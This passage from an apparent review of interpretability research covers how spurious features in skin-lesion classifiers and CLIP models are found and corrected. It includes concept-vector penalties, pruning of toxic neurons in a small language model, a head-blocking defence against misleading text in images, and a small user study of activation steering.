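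The researchers tried two repairs. In one, they deleted 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious from the 512 in the layer before the output. In the other, they retrained the model after removing affected pictures and pasting artefacts at random onto others. Both repairs slightly raised accuracy on pictures without artefacts, with melanoma accuracy going from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent, but only retraining made the model much less sensitive to the artefacts. After the deletion, adding a red tint still cut accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20 per cent, so the artefacts must also have affected the answer in other ways. This drop is surprising, because the audit had found that red skin counted in favour of "other". An artificial tint may affect the model differently from naturally red skin.

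### Looking inside CLIP

SemanticLens depends on CLIP, which has hidden dependencies of its own. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, examined several CLIP models. The individual neurons of such transformers are often hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as many features, few of them active at once. Theirs had 30,000 features, of which at most 64 could be active for any picture. It approximates the activity **x** in CLIP's last layer as a sum:

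**x** ≈ Σ_j a_j × **v**_j + **b**

Each feature j has a fixed direction **v**_j, and a_j is how active it is in the picture. **b** is the same for every picture. In one CLIP model, the features matched 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions. Most features still had low clarity. Strongly active features were usually clearer, with a correlation of 0.75 between activity and clarity.

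CLIP's output y is the cosine similarity between a picture and a text. To find out how much a feature contributed to it, the researchers adapted attribution patching, a technique from research on language models that estimates how the output would change without the feature:

R_j = a_j × ∂y/∂a_j

They compared this with the Logit Lens, a popular technique that measures how well a feature's own direction matches the text. The Logit Lens treats the feature as if it were the only active one, so it gives the same score for every picture. The researchers showed that, under a simplifying assumption, their attribution is proportional to

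LogitLens_j − y × cos(v_j, x)

where v_j and x are the feature's direction and the picture after CLIP's final processing steps. If a feature has a Logit Lens score of 0.2, the output is 0.3 and the feature's similarity to the whole picture is 0.8, the result is 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04. The Logit Lens counts this feature in favour of the text, but removing some of it would raise the output, because the rest of the picture matches the text better.

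In a test on 100 classes, the researchers switched off features in the order of importance each method gave and measured the area under the curve of the falling output. A lower area means a better ranking. Attribution patching scored below 17, the Logit Lens 20, and a random order over 25. The Logit Lens did worse than attribution patching in this test mainly because it ignores how active a feature is. Multiplying its score by the feature's activity removed most of the difference.

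The researchers then looked for features that contributed at least three standard deviations more than usual to a confident but wrong match. They inspected these features by hand and counted more than 220 failure cases of four kinds. Some involved words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". The rest came from writing in the picture or from spurious features. Larger models did better, and fuller text prompts helped, especially with failures caused by writing in the picture.

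Dreyer and colleagues also compared text prompts with simple linear classifiers trained on CLIP's output. The prompts were less affected by spurious features but more affected by ambiguous words and by writing in the images. A classifier avoids the ambiguity of words because it learns from labelled pictures, but it also learns any accidental patterns in them.

The researchers trained a linear classifier for skin lesions on the output of a CLIP model for dermatology, and two of its most influential features encoded a red or pink hue. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanoma from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent and raised it on other lesions from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. After they retrained the classifier with random variation along the direction that encodes red, adding red lowered accuracy on melanoma by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

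### How far to trust the labels

The SemanticLens audit of the melanoma classifier used the same dermatology CLIP model to label neurons. This does not discredit the audit, since a model has to represent redness to recognise a neuron for red skin. But if the CLIP model does not represent a concept, or does not distinguish it from another, the labels will omit that concept or get it wrong. *From What to How* acknowledges this limitation in its own labels, which came from another CLIP model.

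The SemanticLens preprint directly tests label quality. The researchers generated 40 pictures for each candidate label and measured how strongly a neuron responded to them. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the neuron more than those of any other label, and 0 if they activate it least. They compared SemanticLens with INVERT, which relies on human-annotated pictures, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to annotate the pictures and compares the result with the neuron's activity. The table averages the published scores over five classifiers.

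| Source of labels | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paco (objects and their parts) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Broden (objects, colours, textures) | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet (object classes) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

SemanticLens led only on Paco, where cropping probably helped it detect small parts. Its labels are far better than chance, but its advantage over the other two comes more from combining labels with search, relevance and auditing than from the labels themselves.

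Labels also go wrong when the example pictures share something that the component ignores. If most of the cartons in the examples contain cats, the average position moves towards "cat". Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address this problem, with Dreyer as one of three senior authors. Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) pairs each strongly activating picture x⁺ with the most similar picture x⁻, according to CLIP, that activates the neuron less than average. It then subtracts what the two have in common:

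v = φ(x⁺) − γ × ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ × φ(x⁻)

φ is CLIP's list of numbers for a picture, scaled to length 1, and the angle brackets denote the overlap between two lists. The factor γ sets how much of the overlap to subtract, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. CSP adds up the results for all pairs, giving more weight to pictures that activate the neuron more strongly.

Suppose CLIP had only two dimensions, "carton" and "cat". A cat in a carton is (0.6, 0.8), so the best label would be "cat". The paired picture shows a cat alone, (0, 1), and the overlap is 0.8. Subtracting γ times the overlap from the "cat" value gives (0.6, 0) with γ = 1 and (0.6, 0.4) with γ = 0.5, so the best label is "carton" in both cases.

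The main test again generated pictures from each label and measured the neuron's response, as a percentage of its highest activity on real pictures. On ResNet-50, CSP reached 34.4 per cent and SemanticLens 28.2. On one set of SAE features from CLIP, CSP reached 57.2 per cent and SemanticLens 50.4. Averaged over all models and label lists, CSP scored 14 per cent higher than SemanticLens and 6 per cent higher than CLIP-Dissect. CSP labelled one SAE feature "spider web", which activated it much more than the other methods' labels, "spider" and "garden spider".

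Another measure is how closely a neuron's activity follows the presence of the labelled concept in real images, as judged by another CLIP-type model. CSP came second on this measure to Linear Explanations, which uses a neuron's whole range of activity. Labels that describe a neuron's strongest responses are therefore not always the best description of its weaker ones.

Bouanani and colleagues also used the paired pictures to generate new labels, by showing a vision-language model both sets and asking what was present only in the activating one. For 200 SAE features, this produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the model saw only the activating pictures. Adding such labels to the candidates improved the results of all the labelling methods on average.

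Subtraction can remove too much. For an elephant feature, the paired pictures showed other animals in similar surroundings, so CSP removed most of the animal-like content and returned "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it returned "African elephant".

The problem was worse on skin lesions, because the paired pictures were nearly identical to the activating ones (average similarity 0.96). With only the diagnostic classes as labels, full subtraction gave a correlation of 12.2 per cent between activity and label, compared with 18.3 for SemanticLens and 21.5 for CLIP-Dissect. Half subtraction with the newly generated labels gave the highest correlation, 25.3 per cent. CLIP-Dissect reached 22.9 with the same labels, and with only 64 neurons the difference is within the margin of error. Bouanani and colleagues have no general rule for choosing γ, and neither doctors nor other users have yet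 judged whether the new labels are more useful.

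## Correcting models that rely on the wrong features

Faults are often harder to remove than to find. In the SemanticLens audit of the melanoma classifier, a red tint still misled the model after the researchers deleted the suspect neurons, so engineers have to retest a model after every correction. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) organises this work as a cycle: find a spurious feature, locate it in the data, correct the model and test it again. Pahde and Dreyer contributed equally to the paper.

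### One turn of the cycle

In one of their examples, another VGG-16 skin lesion classifier relied on plasters, which appear mostly next to harmless moles in its training pictures.

The researchers found this fault with two methods. CRP revealed a channel whose example pictures all showed plasters. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which, like PCX, groups training pictures by the relevance of the model's units, put the plaster pictures in a separate cluster. It helps to have both methods. In a model that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, CRP exposed a reliance on the letter "L", a lead marker that radiologists place beside the hand, but SpRAy produced no cluster for it. The marker looks larger next to a younger child's hand because all the hands are scaled to a similar size.

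To locate the plasters, the researchers used the pictures they had found to compute a concept activation vector (CAV), **h**, for "plaster". They then ran LRP backwards from the CAV's layer instead of from the model's output, with the starting relevance

R_i = a_i × h_i

where a_i is the activity of unit i and h_i is its entry in the CAV. The resulting map highlights the plaster, and a threshold turns the map into a mask for cutting the plaster out.

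To correct the model, they trained its last layers for ten more passes through the data. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) was the most consistent of the several methods they compared. It adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the model's output is sensitive to pixels inside the mask.

Finally, they pasted the cut-out plasters onto test pictures and compared the model before and after RRR:

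| | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevance on the plaster | 45.5 | 14.3 |
| Accuracy with a pasted plaster | 71.5 | 74.4 |
| Accuracy on the original pictures | 80.1 | 78.0 |

After the correction, the model relied on plasters much less, but its accuracy changed only modestly. Pasting plasters onto the pictures had lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and the correction recovered 2.9 of those points but lowered accuracy on the original pictures by 2.1. Some of the remaining loss on the pictures with pasted plasters may be impossible to recover, because a plaster can cover part of the lesion.

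In a separate run, Pahde and colleagues went through the cycle three times, keeping the earlier penalties so that the model would not relearn old faults. The table shows the share of relevance on each artefact and the model's accuracy on the original images.

| Corrected so far | Skin marker (%) | Plaster (%) | Ruler (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 | 45.5 | 24.2 | 80.1 |
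| Skin marker | 13.1 | 35.0 | 21.3 | 80.0 |
| Skin marker, plaster | 12.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 79.7 |
| All three | 14.6 | 15.7 | 8.5 | 79.9 |

Correcting for the skin marker also reduced the reliance on plasters, probably because the model represents the two with overlapping features. No new faults appeared, but the researchers warn that retraining more of the network might introduce some. When they added artificial text to a tenth of the melanoma pictures, VGG-16 came to depend on it so strongly that retraining only the last layers with RRR raised accuracy on pictures with the text from 19.1 to just 32.4 per cent.

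The cycle also depends on finding most of the affected pictures. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the cycle by using the first CAV to search for unlabelled affected pictures. The new labels then yield a better CAV.

### Penalising sensitivity to a concept

RRR needs a mask, so it cannot handle a spurious feature that has no particular location, such as brightness. Methods that work with CAVs have no such restriction, but the two that Pahde and colleagues tried left the plaster's share of relevance above 41 per cent. Both add or remove activity along the CAV without directly penalising the model for using it. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced a method that does, called Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC). It adds this term to the training objective:

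L_RR(x) = ( ∇_a f(a(x)) · **h** )²

Here a(x) is the activity that picture x causes in the CAV's layer, and f is the rest of the network. The gradient ∇_a f measures how much the output changes with each unit's activity. Its product with **h** measures how much the output changes when the activity moves slightly along the CAV. Squaring this product penalises both increases and decreases in the output. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the layers up to the CAV stay frozen so that **h** still represents the same feature.

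Suppose the layer has two units and the plaster direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient is (3, 1), the sensitivity is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 and the penalty is 6.76. If the gradient is (4, −3), the sensitivity is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. Adding a plaster then no longer changes the model's output, although the model still uses both units.

The penalty can also apply to a single class. In one experiment, the researchers taught models to associate a timestamp with the tench, a fish. Suppressing the timestamp for every class lowered accuracy on related classes such as "digital clock", where digits are valid evidence. Penalising the timestamp only for "tench" avoided this loss of accuracy.

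Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC on three networks and four datasets. With the artefact present, it was the most accurate method in eleven of the twelve cases and tied for first in the twelfth. On X-rays with artificially raised brightness, it increased VGG-16's accuracy from 49.8 to 77.7 per cent without reducing accuracy on ordinary X-rays. RRR brought no improvement there because its mask had to cover the whole image.

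Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 1 point in seven of the twelve cases. The losses were larger on skin lesions, where the artefact was a message hidden in the pixel values and almost invisible to the eye:

| Network | Clean, before (%) | Clean, after (%) | With message, before (%) | With message, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.2 | 74.3 | 34.9 | 57.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 71.2 |
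| EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 75.6 |

The researchers expected some loss, since useful features may partly share the artefact's direction. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common the artefact is. On these figures, the correction improves EfficientNet's overall accuracy only if more than about 30 per cent of new pictures contain the message, while 8 per cent is enough for VGG-16.

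### Finding the right direction

The penalty works only if **h** points along the concept. Researchers usually train a linear classifier to separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it, and use the classifier's weights as the CAV. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues show that these weights can point in a different direction, because the classifier also uses unrelated signals if they help it separate the two groups.

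If one unit responds to both plasters and red skin, and another only to red skin, subtracting the second unit's activity from the first leaves a signal for plasters alone. The best classifier for plasters therefore has the weights (1, −1). But adding a plaster changes only the first unit, so the true direction is (1, 0). A model with the gradient (1, 1) would incur no penalty along (1, −1), even though adding a plaster would still change its output.

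The researchers instead propose a pattern-based CAV:

**h** = Σ_x (a(x) − ā) × (t − t̄)

The label t indicates whether picture x has the concept, and ā and t̄ are averages over all the pictures. Because there are only two labels, **h** points from the average activity without the concept to the average activity with it. In the example, redness is equally common in both groups, so it cancels out, leaving (1, 0).

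Dreyer and colleagues added artefacts to images and measured how the activations of VGG-16 changed. The cosine similarity between the concept activation vector (CAV) and the average change was above 0.9 for pattern-based CAVs and below 0.6 for CAVs from linear classifiers.

The choice of CAV also affects the correction. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures in a training set and then applied RR-ClArC. The timestamp's share of VGG-16's relevance fell from 62 to 26 per cent with the pattern-based CAV, but only to 54 per cent with the best of the others. ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures with timestamps rose from 54 to 73 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the best alternative. However, its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84 to 76 per cent, much more than with the other CAVs, so the penalty can still damage useful features even when the direction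 is more accurate.

With real plasters, the pattern-based CAV had no advantage on ResNet-18 and scored about 3 points lower on EfficientNet. The researchers point out that plasters had little effect on these two networks to begin with. They also recommend the classifier's weights for deciding whether a concept is present in a picture, where the only aim is to separate pictures that contain the concept from those that don't.

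Pattern-based CAVs can also pick up unintended features. If plasters appear mainly beside harmless moles, the difference between the averages will include features of harmless moles. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured a similar effect with light reflections on skin. A pattern-based CAV from ordinary pictures had a similarity of 0.47 to the true change in activity, compared with 0.62 when they used pairs of pictures that differed only in the reflection. Such pairs are easy to make for a reflection or a timestamp, but harder for a patient's age, for example.

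### Correcting only when necessary

Because no direction is perfect, Bareeva and colleagues limit when the correction applies. They start from Projective ClArC (P-ClArC), one of the two CAV methods in *Reveal to Revise*, which needs no retraining. While the model runs, P-ClArC changes the activity **a** to

**a**′ = **a** − **v** × ( **v** · (**a** − **z**) )

where **v** is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and **z** is the average activity of pictures without the artefact. This sets the activity along **v** to its average for clean pictures. If that average is 1, a picture with a reflection and a value of 5 is reset to 1, but so is a picture of pale skin with a value of 3. The pale skin may have been useful evidence.

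The reactive version, R-ClArC, first checks a condition and otherwise leaves the picture alone. The paper lists five possible conditions:

- The model predicts a class associated with the artefact.
- A detector finds the artefact in the picture.
- The artefact contributes to the prediction.
- The prediction follows a strategy that someone has marked as faulty, for example with PCX.
- An expert decides that a correction is needed.

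Bareeva and colleagues tested the first two conditions, separately and together. The correction covered plasters, skin markers and reflections. The table shows the accuracy on clean pictures and on pictures with an added reflection.

| Network and pictures | No correction (%) | Always (%) | Class condition (%) | Both conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
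| VGG-16, clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-18, reflection | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16, reflection | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 63.0 |

Correcting every picture greatly reduced accuracy, and the loss grew with the number of artefacts. Correcting only the pictures that met both conditions prevented nearly all of this loss. On synthetic pictures of birds with ten spurious background objects, P-ClArC, which corrects every picture, reduced VGG-16's accuracy on clean pictures from 91.8 to 4.6 per cent, while R-ClArC with both conditions kept it at 91.8.

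The drawback is that R-ClArC does nothing when the condition fails to trigger. With both conditions, VGG-16 gained only 7 points on pictures with reflections, compared with 37 when the correction always applied. The class condition alone was a better compromise. It helped all three networks on these pictures, although EfficientNet lost almost 7 points on clean ones. Choosing between the conditions means weighing missed corrections against unnecessary ones. Even a correction that triggers at the right time can remove valid features, because the underlying method is the same.

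### Removing parts of language models and CLIP

Two papers from 2025 correct models by removing components, without any retraining. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, apply this to toxic text. They use LRP to calculate each component's average relevance for ordinary text and for toxic responses, and rank the components by the difference:

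R_diff = R_general − R_toxic

They score each neuron by subtracting its relevance for toxic text from its relevance for ordinary text, then remove the neurons with the lowest scores. A neuron with relevances of 0.1 for ordinary text and 0.6 for toxic text scores −0.5, so they remove it before one with relevances of 0.7 and 0.8, which scores −0.1. The second neuron is more likely to stay because the model also relies on it for ordinary text.

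The researchers used 128 samples of ordinary web text and 93 prompts that had produced highly toxic responses from OPT, a language model with 125 million parameters. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3 per cent of those in the affected layers, lowered the average toxicity of the model's responses without making it worse at predicting ordinary text. In a similar test, removing about 7,000 individual weights reduced repetitive output.

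The effect varied between responses. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues also compared individual responses on the same prompts they had used to find the neurons, so the comparison is little evidence of how the correction works on new prompts. OPT is tiny by current standards, and they did not test the correction on the paper's larger Llama models.

The other paper, *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), which Dreyer co-authored, presents a defence against one of the faults he and his colleagues had found in CLIP, its tendency to rely on writing in a picture instead of the picture's content. CLIP's image model divides a picture into patches, and components called attention heads carry information from the patches to a summary position, which the model uses to classify the picture. The researchers measured what share of each head's attention to the picture fell on text, and found a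 few heads in the second half of the network that specialise in text.

Dyslexify goes through the heads in order of this share and blocks their contribution to the summary position. It keeps a head blocked only if this improves accuracy on pictures with misleading text. It stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by 1 percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. In the five CLIP models tested, it blocked at most 10.1 per cent of the heads.

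Dyslexify raised accuracy on a 100-class dataset with misleading text by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on the original pictures fell by less than 1 point. The largest loss on any ordinary dataset was 1.7 points, for aircraft types. Dyslexify beat Defense-Prefix, an existing defence that requires training, on two of three datasets with real writing, but did much worse on the third (60.6 against 82.8 per cent). In a CLIP model for skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and Dyslexify restored up to 19.

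The defence suits applications that don't need to read text. It protects only the summary position. Many systems that combine CLIP with a language model also use the individual patches, so the text may still reach them. Hufe and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

### Steering by hand

All these methods require someone to suspect a particular feature first. In their 2026 interview study, Labarta and colleagues examined how people form and test such suspicions when they can change a model's components themselves. They used SemanticLens as a web tool, with features from a sparse autoencoder as the components. The tool shows the features that contributed most to a prediction, with labels and example pictures, and gives each one a slider m from −1 to 1:

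a′ = a × (1 + m)

A value of −1 turns the feature off, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 doubles its activity. The tool is built on X-SYS, a system design from 2026.

The participants were eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, only one of whom had used activation steering before. Each had about 40 minutes for two debugging tasks on CLIP. In one, text in the image made CLIP answer wrongly. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the prediction towards a lower-status job, for example from doctor to nurse. For each task, participants first saw only the explanations and then got the sliders.

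With explanations alone, all eight participants looked for features that seemed to go with the wrong answer. When they could use the sliders, they all tested an idea by changing a feature and watching the prediction. Six stated a hypothesis beforehand, and the other two found one by trying things out. Everyone corrected both faults, after an average of 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. One participant corrected the text failure without recognising its cause, so a successful correction does not prove that the user understands the fault.

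After steering, six of the eight participants based their trust on how the model responded rather than on whether the explanation sounded plausible. Three wanted further validation, such as results on a full test set, before they would trust it. Participants could see that the prediction changed, but only one correctly understood what the slider did, and several thought it changed the model's weights.

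Seven participants mostly suppressed suspect features, and only two strengthened features that supported the right answer. The tool may have encouraged this by ranking features by how much they contributed to the wrong prediction.

Three participants worried that changing one feature might affect others, and two worried that steering too strongly might make the model worse overall. One suggested that the tool display a global score to help users decide, "is fixing this behavior locally worth the global effects?" Three pointed out that correcting the model's behavior on one picture does not show that the same change will work on others. The test sets in *Reveal to Revise* and the later correction papers address this concern, but the steering study had no such test.

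Eight participants are enough to reveal possible habits and misunderstandings, but not to estimate how common they are. Everyone saw the explanations before the sliders, so part of the change in reasoning may have come from practice. The faults were also easy to spot, since the writing and the person's gender were visible in the pictures. One participant asked for a case they could not have worked out without the tool, which would be a much better test of whether steering helps.
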